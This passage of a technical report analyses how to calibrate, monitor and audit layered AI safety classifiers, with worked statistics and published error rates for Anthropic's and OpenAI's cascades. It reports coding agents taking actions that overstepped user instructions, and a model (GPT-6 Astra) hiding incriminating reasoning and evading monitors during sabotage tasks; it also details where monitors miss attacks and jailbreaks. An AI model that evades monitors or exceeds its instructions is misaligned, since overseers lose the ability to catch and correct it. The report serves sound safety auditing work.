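(errors + 1) / (calibration cases + 1) ≤ α

If the hospital kept the first threshold at 0.3 and adjusted only the second, this rule would allow a second threshold of 0.7, because 25/501 is just under 5%. Learn then Test rejected the same setting.

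The rules differ because conformal risk control limits only the average miss rate. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this average is taken over both the random choice of calibration cases and the next case. If many hospitals used conformal risk control with a fine grid of thresholds, about 47% of them would have a true miss rate above 5%, and the others would bring the average down. Under Learn then Test, at most 5% of hospitals would exceed the limit. An auditor who has to approve one hospital's system needs the second kind of guarantee.

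Conformal risk control also requires that a more cautious setting never turns a correct result into an error, which *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) calls the key assumption. Some cascades violate this assumption. Suppose a small model decides the orders it is confident about and hands the rest to a larger model. Requiring more confidence seems cautious, but it sends more orders to the larger model, which may pass a dangerous order that the small one would have stopped.

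*Conformal Risk Control* shows that without this assumption, the average error can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) sets out one remedy, which is to count each case's error as the worst it would produce at the chosen setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee but can make the thresholds needlessly strict. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee can be based on a more general property, stability, which means roughly that adding or removing one calibration case barely affects the result. Learn then Test doesn't need the assumption in any form.

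### Judges that pass on doubtful cases

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) used fixed sequence testing to calibrate a chain of language model judges. Each judge compares two texts, predicts which one most people would prefer, and gives a confidence score. If the score reaches that judge's threshold, the chain accepts the prediction. Otherwise the comparison goes to a stronger judge. If the last judge's score also falls below its threshold, the chain returns no prediction, much as a safety system might return "review".

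To set the first judge's threshold, the researchers start near 1 and lower it step by step, as long as they can be confident that the judge's rate of disagreement with people stays below the limit. They then calibrate each later judge only on the cases that the earlier ones left undecided. With three judges, each calibration can use a third of δ. The chain's overall disagreement rate is a weighted average of the judges' rates on the cases they decided, so it can't exceed the highest of them. As in Viola and Jones's cascade, each stage is measured on the cases that reach it, so the stages don't need to be independent.

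The method also needs a good measure of confidence, because the probabilities that the models assigned to their own verdicts overstated how often people would agree. It therefore prompts the judge several times, each time with examples of one annotator's choices, and averages the results. On one dataset, this cut the typical gap between GPT-4's confidence and its actual agreement with people from 22 to 10 percentage points. Better confidence scores let the chain decide more cases, but they don't strengthen the guarantee.

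The researchers tested a chain of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 1,000 random splits of each dataset into calibration and test cases, with δ at 10%. For comparison, they set GPT-4's threshold to the lowest value that met the target on the calibration cases, without a statistical test.

| Dataset | Target agreement | Chain: cases decided | Chain: splits that met the target | GPT-4 without a test: cases decided | GPT-4 without a test: splits that met the target |
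|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Chatbot answers from real users | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Benchmark for judges | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% | 42.9% | 56.5% |

Without a test, GPT-4 met its target only about half the time, as the hospital example suggests. The chain met it in just over 90% of splits and decided roughly as many cases.

But the chain left between 37% and 57% of cases undecided. Those cases were harder for people too. On the chatbot answers, an average of 82% of annotators sided with the majority on undecided cases, compared with 90% on decided ones. Prompting each judge five times made the chain cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every case. With one prompt per judge, the chain cost a third less than GPT-4, and the share of cases it decided fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%. All three models are old now, so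 today's costs and coverage would differ.

A hospital couldn't adopt this guarantee unchanged, because agreement with people is a poor measure when dangerous cases are rare. Only one in 1,000 of its orders is dangerous, so a chain that passed every order would agree with the pharmacists 99.9% of the time and miss every dangerous one. The hospital would need to set separate limits for misses and false alarms. Pharmacists would also have to review the undecided orders, which would number 440,000 in a million if the chain left 44% undecided, as it did with the summaries.

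### When the cases change

All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the calibration cases and go through the same system. Jung and colleagues departed mildly from this by calibrating on answers from one group of chatbots and testing on answers from another. The chain still met each target in at least 90% of splits, although at the 85% target it decided only 55.4% of cases. This was an easy test, because the judges stayed the same and the questions came from the same source.

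*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* includes a harder case. The researchers set the threshold of one safeguard, a probe that reads a model's internal activity, to block 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions. At that threshold, the probe blocked 15% of one set of harmless prompts and 26% of another. Both sets came from safety benchmarks, so many of the prompts probably resembled harmful ones.

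A hospital's miss rate can rise without any change to the software. Suppose its system misses 2% of dangerous orders for adults and 12% of those for children. If 10% of dangerous orders are for children, the overall miss rate is 3%. If the hospital opens a children's ward and that share rises to 40%, the miss rate becomes 6%, over the 5% limit. Separate limits for adults and children would be more reliable, because a change in the mix wouldn't affect them. An adversary could change the mix of orders much further.

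### When the system changes

A guarantee covers only the exact system that the developers tested. Weng, Feng and Xie found that editing a prompt without changing its meaning can change verdicts. Such an edit can also shift the scores that the thresholds depend on. A new rule in the first layer of a cascade changes which cases the second layer receives. Under veto wiring, a rule that can only add stops won't increase misses, so the limit on misses still holds, but the limit on false alarms may not.

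After an edit, the hospital can run its 500 stored calibration orders through the new system, provided nobody used those orders to design the edit. But each edit the managers test on the same orders adds a hypothesis, and with enough attempts a bad version will pass by luck. They have to include the earlier attempts in the correction or collect new orders.

Seemingly technical details can matter as much as the wording. Yang normally gave the judges ten actions at a time. On a sample of about 100 actions per judge, giving them one at a time changed whether an action counted as missed in 6% to 12% of cases, though some of those changes may have been ordinary variation between runs. Yang also found that the software used to query the judges had been adding the titles of project notes to the prompt Yang had written. Removing the titles changed few verdicts.

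### When another version answers

Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches in Yang's main collection instead of the requested Claude Opus 5, a newer model. Twelve of those 50 batches followed a refusal. Yang had planned to keep only the batches from the more common version, assuming that switches would be rare. That would have left 279 of the 560 dangerous actions, so Yang kept all the batches and also reported the two versions separately.

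A hospital could calibrate on a mixture of two versions if chance decided which one answered. But Opus 4.8's share of the dangerous actions ranged from 32% to 79% across the three test sets, so a guarantee based on one set's mixture wouldn't cover the others.

A change of version can greatly change a classifier's error rates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 of 560 dangerous actions (counting review as a catch), so a user could have been 95% confident that its miss rate on such actions was below 5.5%. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95, or 17%. It also raised fewer false alarms, 4 on 379 safe actions compared with 76, so the update had much the same effect as raising a threshold.

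The model version alone doesn't explain the judge's errors. In an earlier collection that Yang's records also attribute to Sonnet 4.6, the judge missed 38 dangerous actions and raised only 6 false alarms. That collection used different instructions and presented the cases to the judge differently. A hospital therefore has to calibrate the model under the conditions in which the model will be used.

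Requesting a fixed version seems to help. When Yang repeated the collection with exact version numbers for all three Claude models, the requested version answered every call. An alias is a general name that the provider can point at any version, so it doesn't guarantee which version will answer. Yang requested "deepseek-chat" 1,638 times, and the log lists deepseek-v4-flash as the model that answered every time.

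### When the same input gives a different output

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* reports that 6.3% of 700 responses changed when the same prompts were run again, even though the model was supposed to pick the most probable next word every time. Typically the two responses were identical for about 450 characters and then diverged. When two candidate words are almost equally probable, rounding differences can determine which one the model picks, and the rounding depends on which other prompts the computer processes at the same time. The language model that graded the responses changed its score in 17.6% of repeated pairs, but its label in only 4.7%.

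This variation doesn't end a guarantee if it is the same during calibration and in use, because the miss rate then averages over runs as well as cases. The hospital should run each calibration order exactly as the live system would. If it takes the majority of five answers during calibration but uses a single answer in practice, the guarantee doesn't apply to the live system.

Variation between runs also makes changes to the model harder to detect. A hospital might rerun a fixed set of orders every week to check for such changes. It first needs to know how many verdicts differ between runs of the same version, or it will mistake ordinary variation for an update.

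### Monitoring that allows repeated checks

After the system goes live, pharmacists can keep labelling orders so that managers can check whether the miss rate is still below 5%. An ordinary significance test is valid only if it is run once. If the managers test at the 5% level at ten evenly spaced times, the chance of at least one false warning is about 19%, and if they keep testing indefinitely, they will eventually get one.

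Some tests stay valid however often one checks the results, and a betting game shows how they work. A gambler starts with $1 and, before each dangerous order that the pharmacists check, bets that the system missed it. The money doubles after a miss and shrinks to 94.7% after a catch. At a miss rate of exactly 5%, the bet is fair, because 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 ≈ 1. At lower rates, the gambler loses on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching $20 in a fair or losing game is at most 1 in 20. The managers can therefore check the gambler's total after every order and raise the alarm at $20. If the miss rate is 5% or lower, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

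After n orders with k misses, the gambler has

2ᵏ × 0.947ⁿ⁻ᵏ

dollars. Twelve misses in 100 orders give about $35, which is enough for an alarm, while 11 give about $17. If the miss rate rose to 10%, the alarm would take roughly 160 dangerous orders on average. If it rose to 17%, the rate at which Sonnet 5 missed Yang's actions, the alarm would take about 45. Dangerous orders are rare in live traffic, but a hospital that planted ten a day would detect the second change in less than a week, provided the change affected the kinds of order it planted.

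A long good record makes the game slower to detect a change. After 1,000 orders with 24 misses, the gambler has almost nothing left, and a jump to a 17% miss rate would take about 540 orders to detect instead of 45. The managers should therefore start a new game at regular intervals and after every known change. Each new game has its own 5% risk of a false alarm.

A confidence sequence extends the idea to every possible miss rate. It is a range that is recalculated as labels arrive and contains the true rate at all times with a probability of at least 95%, as long as the rate doesn't change. One version spreads the gambler's bets evenly over all the alternatives. It keeps each miss rate p that satisfies

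P(exactly k misses in n orders, if the miss rate is p) > 0.05 / (n + 1)

For 12 misses in 500 orders, the range is 0.6% to 5.9%. An ordinary 95% interval, which is valid for only a single look, is 1.2% to 4.2%. The first range is wider because it has to remain valid whenever the auditor looks.

Without any labels, the managers can track how many orders each layer stops, escalates or sends for review, and how often a call fails. A change as large as the 19-percentage-point difference in false alarm rate between the two Sonnet versions would be obvious within hours. But a rise in misses alone would not show up in these figures. If misses went from 3% to 17% of the 1,000 dangerous orders, the system would stop only 140 fewer orders out of a million.

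### What to log, and when to audit again

For most of the judges, Yang published a record of each call with the model version requested and the version served, the time, the reason the model stopped writing, any refusal, and a hash of the prompt and the output. A hash is a short code that changes if the text changes, so it can reveal an edit without exposing the text. A hospital would need to record more, because it also has to reconstruct what the whole system did.

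| Log for each order | Use in an audit |
|---|---|
| Requested and served version | Find verdicts from versions that nobody calibrated |
| Time, and a hash of the full prompt, including anything the software adds | Detect edits and unexpected context |
| Version of the rules, and the thresholds in force | Identify which tested system the order went through |
| Every layer's raw output, score and verdict | Recalculate errors without a rerun, which might give different answers |
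| Timeouts, refusals and unreadable answers | Check whether failures concentrate on dangerous orders |
| The order's chance of selection for labelling, and any label | Weight the estimate of missed orders correctly |
| What the pharmacist decided after a review verdict | Count the review as a catch or a miss |

Any of the following should trigger a new audit:

- A version that the hospital hasn't calibrated answers a call.
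- Someone edits a prompt, a rule or a threshold, or changes how the software groups cases.
- The monitoring game reaches $20.
- The share of orders that a layer stops, escalates or sends for review leaves its usual range.
- The hospital starts treating a new group of patients or using drugs that the calibration orders didn't include.
- There are signs that someone is searching for orders that get through.

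The software can act on the first trigger immediately by checking the served version against a list of calibrated versions and treating a mismatch like a timeout. Under a strict union, the order would then wait for a pharmacist. This would have affected 45% of the Opus batches in Yang's main collection, so a hospital that adopts the rule needs either a reliable way to keep the version fixed or enough pharmacists to review the held orders when the provider changes it.

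## What developers have published about the errors of deployed cascades

An outside auditor rarely gets logs like these and usually has to start from what the developer has published. Anthropic and OpenAI have published error rates for three cascades built for their commercial products. All three use some form of escalation wiring, so anything the first layer clears never reaches a later one.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

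*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop its models from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its first layer is a linear probe. As the protected model writes an answer, it computes many internal numbers, called activations, for each word or word part. The probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds the results to get a harm score, and smooths the score so that one odd word can't trigger an alarm. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. In the paper's example, a probe uses about 377,000 operations per word or word part, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model.

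If the probe's score passes a threshold, a second model, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the user's messages together with the answer. The final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

This design combines escalation with a weighted sum. The probe's score determines whether the classifier runs, and then has more than half the weight in the final score. Suppose the system stops any exchange with a final score above 0. If the probe gives an exchange −3, just high enough to escalate it, and the classifier gives it 2, the final score is −0.75 and the exchange passes, although the classifier alone would have stopped it. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −2, the system stops an exchange that the classifier alone would have released. An auditor therefore needs each layer's scores, because the yes-or-no verdicts aren't enough to work out the system's errors.

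Anthropic ran the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 in a "shadow deployment", which normally means that the software records its verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of traffic for refusal, or about one in 110 of the escalated exchanges.

The paper compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% published for Anthropic's first system, which gives the 87% drop that Anthropic announced. Cunningham and colleagues also built their own version of the older design, which refused 0.073% of production traffic. The final system's rate is about a third lower than that. Two intermediate designs refused less than the final system, at 0.038% and 0.036%. These rates come from different periods and different protected models, so differences in traffic may explain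 some of the variation.

The reduction in computing is clearer. The final system uses about 2.5% as much computing as the most compute-intensive design, in which a Haiku-sized model reads every exchange, and about 3.5% as much as the older design.

### Why a refusal rate is not a miss rate

Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries". The paper defines it as the share of all queries that were refused, and doesn't report how many of the refused queries were harmful. The figure is still an upper limit on false alarms, because the system can't have wrongly refused more queries than it refused in total.

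The refusal rate does not limit the miss rate. Suppose 200 of a million exchanges are dangerous and the system stops 500 exchanges, a refusal rate of 0.05%. The miss rate is 5% if 190 of the stopped exchanges are dangerous, but 90% if only 20 are. A developer can also lower the refusal rate just by raising a threshold, which lets more dangerous exchanges through.

To estimate the miss rate, someone would have to label a sample of the exchanges that passed, including some of the 94.5% of traffic that the probe never escalated. The paper doesn't report such a sample. It also doesn't give the probe's miss rate at the production threshold. An auditor would want that figure first, because the system misses at least as many dangerous exchanges as the probe does.

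The closest substitute is a test on about 7,000 stored exchanges in which people tried to get weapons-related information. With the probe alone, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The threshold for flagging was much stricter than a first stage needs, so the production probe should let fewer through. But some of the 7,000 attempts may have failed without any classifier, and counting those lowers the success rate. The paper counts an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged the answer at any point, even if harmful text had already appeared, and notes that this may understate the success rate.

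Anthropic's figures for its first system allow a better estimate of the miss rate. The classifiers cut the success rate of the test attacks from 86% to 4.4%, so they missed about 5% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

In about 198,000 attempts on the new system, testers found one strategy that worked on most of the eight target questions and none that worked on all of them. Cunningham and colleagues divide the number of such strategies by the number of attempts. This rate measures how much searching a successful attack takes, not what share of harmful exchanges the system misses, and it is very imprecise when based on one find. Testers had found 13 such strategies in 695,000 attempts on the older design. If the two systems were equally robust, a result at least this favorable to the new one would still occur about 15% of the time. The result also depends on who is searching.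 Against an intermediate design, testers in the paid program found no strategy that worked on every question, but experts outside the program did.

### Whether the probe and the classifier complement each other

Cunningham and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the probe catches attacks that the classifier misses. The first comes from the 7,000 stored exchanges, none from people whose attempts Anthropic had used for training. The researchers set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, so that none could look better by refusing more. Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku-based classifier let fewer attacks succeed than either did alone. This combination also worked better than averaging the scores of two separate classifiers, which takes more compute.

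The second is a Spearman rank correlation, which measures how similarly two classifiers rank the same exchanges from least to most dangerous. It was lower between the probe and a classifier than between two classifiers. The paper concludes that the probe and the classifiers "make more independent errors", but the correlation is calculated from scores rather than errors, so it has the same weakness as Liu's correlations between detectors. A count of the attacks that both layers missed would be more informative, but the paper doesn't give one.

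The first kind of evidence is stronger because it measures what gets past the combination, but it has weaknesses. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same exchanges they used to report the results, which makes the combinations look better than they would on new exchanges, although equal weights did almost as well for the pair of the probe and the Haiku-based classifier. The probe in these tests read the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, while the production probe reads those of Sonnet 4.5. The probe and the classifiers were trained on the same kind of synthetic data, so a gap in that data could affect both layers.

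### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a simpler form of escalation for ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs code for its user. A fast topic classifier determines whether content is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model decides whether it falls into a prohibited category, such as help with weaponization, and the system can then block it. The two tiers check user messages, tool calls and final answers, so a dangerous exchange may have to get past them several times.

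| | Topic classifier | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What it has to find | Any biology content | Dangerous biology content |
| Test cases | A sample resembling live traffic | Deliberately difficult cases |
| Source of the labels | Synthetic | Biology experts |
| Recall | 96.0% | 83.8% |
| Precision | 73.7% | 64.7% |

The system's recall would be the product of the two tiers' recalls, 80.4%, if OpenAI had measured the monitor on the dangerous content that the topic classifier escalated. If it had instead measured both tiers on the same full set of dangerous cases, the system's recall would depend on how much their misses overlapped. The classifier would miss 4.0% of the cases and the monitor 16.2%. The system would catch 79.8% if none of these misses overlapped and 83.8% if the monitor also missed everything that the classifier missed. These two figures are the Fréchet bounds.

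But OpenAI tested the tiers on different cases with different labels, so neither calculation describes the real system. The bigger problem is that the topic classifier's 96% recall is for biology in general. If 100 of 10,000 biology exchanges are dangerous, the 400 that the classifier misses could include none of the dangerous ones or all of them. The published figures therefore allow an end-to-end recall anywhere from 0% to 83.8% on cases as hard as those in the monitor's test.

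The lower end is very unlikely for openly worded requests, because a question about growing a dangerous virus is obviously about biology. Low recall is harder to rule out when someone has disguised the topic. The upper end may be too low for ordinary traffic, because the monitor's test set included attacks that an earlier version had missed and cases on the border between high and low risk. Its recall on typical dangerous content could well be above 83.8%.

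OpenAI also trained the protected model to refuse dangerous requests, which adds another layer. On difficult prompts from testers with relevant doctorates, the model gave a safe response 87.9% of the time. The card describes the other 12.1% as the cases that need the remaining safeguards, but doesn't give the monitor's recall on them. The share of responses that are unsafe and get past the monitor could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 12.1%, depending on how often the monitor fails to recognize the same unsafe content as the model.

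Outsiders could examine this system in more depth than most. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, its policy text and the reasoning of its monitor models. According to OpenAI, the institute also had access to versions with some safeguards switched off, which testers need to measure each layer's contribution. According to the card, the institute found seven attacks that worked across many requests, all of which OpenAI says it patched. The card doesn't give error rates from this work. FAR.AI, a research organization, tested the agent for 40 hours and found three partial weaknesses. It warned that the safeguards relied so heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use that the monitoring could be a single point of failure.

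The 2025 figures don't apply to OpenAI's current systems. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes newly added classifiers that read the model's activations, as Anthropic's probe does, and can interrupt an answer. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, writes that the two-tier monitor is still in use and now also covers cybersecurity. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on the model without its production classifiers, and warns that they measure only one layer. In one test, the model passes only if it withstands all n attempts allowed. This represents a persistent adversary better than an average over attempts does. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the same model doesn't report the biology monitor's recall.

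The Astra card also shows that a layer that reads a model's reasoning can work less well on a new model. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol had and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when instructed to do so during certain sabotage tasks. A monitor's recall on one model's reasoning is therefore weak evidence of its recall on the next model's.

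### The classifier behind auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode is the only one of the three cascades with stage-by-stage error rates measured on the same cases. The first stage errs on the side of flagging actions, and the second releases flagged actions that it classifies as acceptable. Anthropic tested both stages on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send confidential data outside a company. The first stage missed 1.8% of them, and the whole cascade missed 5.7%.

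These figures give the second stage's error rates on the cases it receives. It releases about 95% of the harmless actions that the first stage flags, along with 11% of the flagged actions that overstepped a user's instructions and 4% of the flagged data leaks. The figures don't measure its performance on the dangerous actions that the first stage passes, so an auditor couldn't use them to predict the errors of the same two stages under veto wiring.

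The figures for actions that overstepped instructions come from only 52 cases. A 95% interval for the cascade's 17% miss rate runs from about 8% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% would be 3.4 of the 52 actions, so it can't be a simple count. It may be an average over several runs, but Anthropic doesn't explain it. The 52 cases include only actions that an employee had denied or someone had flagged afterwards, so any that nobody noticed are missing.

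Later tests gave quite different miss rates. In an August 2026 announcement, Anthropic described an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who saw one clearly dangerous command during a coding session and could approve or reject it. Anthropic gives five of the figures in the table (1,053, 143, 937, 800 and 6), and the other four can be calculated from them.

| | Classifier missed | Classifier caught | Total |
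|---|---|---|---|
| Person missed | 110 | 800 | 910 |
| Person caught | 6 | 137 | 143 |
| Total | 116 | 937 | 1,053 |

The classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and the human testers missed 86%. The product rule predicts that both would miss 100 commands, close to the 110 observed. φ is 0.09, but its maximum at these miss rates is 0.14. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier caught and only 5% of those it missed. If the commands were independent trials, chance would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. Adding a reviewer like these testers to the classifier would have reduced the misses only from 116 to 110. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were in a test environment rather than working on their own code. Their catch rate also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

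Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of these attacks to improve the classifier, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% figure covers both the attacks Anthropic had used and others it had never seen. On the unseen attacks alone, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic.

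BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives a secondhand account of a test from outside the company, with a much less favorable result. The test focused on requests that left the agent's authority unclear. A Claude model did the first round of labelling, and people checked its labels.

| Dangerous cases | Number | Auto mode's miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions that overstepped instructions | 52 | 17% |
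| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Commands shown to paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after the improvements | Not given | 7% |
| Scenarios in the outside test | 142 | 81% |

These rates can all be correct, because the tests used different cases and different versions of the classifier. The miss rate also depends on which actions are counted. The outside test counted every dangerous action, including those that auto mode's rules allow without running the classifier. Among the actions that were supposed to reach the classifier, the miss rate was 70%.

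Another of Anthropic's results shows why a baseline without the safeguard is necessary. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, using instructions hidden in web pages and other content. None succeeded. But with permission checks switched off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%, which is less than one success in 720 attempts. Auto mode had almost no successful attacks to stop, so the result is evidence about the models more than about the classifier.

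Anthropic also compared real sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those in which a person approved each action. It looked only at sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, so the comparison excludes any harm the pipeline missed. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In an update dated October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, but noted that this data applies only to Claude Code.

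### What each developer reports and omits

| | Constitutional Classifiers++ | Monitor in ChatGPT agent (2025) | Auto mode classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Escalation, then a weighted sum | Escalation | Escalation, after rules that let some actions skip it |
| Share the first stage escalates | 5.5% of live traffic | Omitted | 8.5% of harmless actions |
| False alarms | At most 0.05% of live traffic | Precision of each tier, but no false alarm rate | 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions |
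| First-stage misses | Omitted for the production threshold | 4% of biology content, with no figure for dangerous content | 6.6% and 1.8%, on two sets of cases |
| Misses of the whole system | Omitted for live traffic | Omitted | 5.7% to 17% in Anthropic's own tests and Apollo's |
| Second stage measured on what the first escalates | Not separately | No | Yes |
| Joint misses of the layers | Omitted, apart from a chart of rank correlations | Omitted | Omitted for the two stages, but available for the classifier and human reviewers |
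| Outside testing | Paid testers, with UK AISI, its US counterpart and FAR.AI attacking various versions | UK AISI, its US counterpart and FAR.AI | Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs, and anyone who uses the product |
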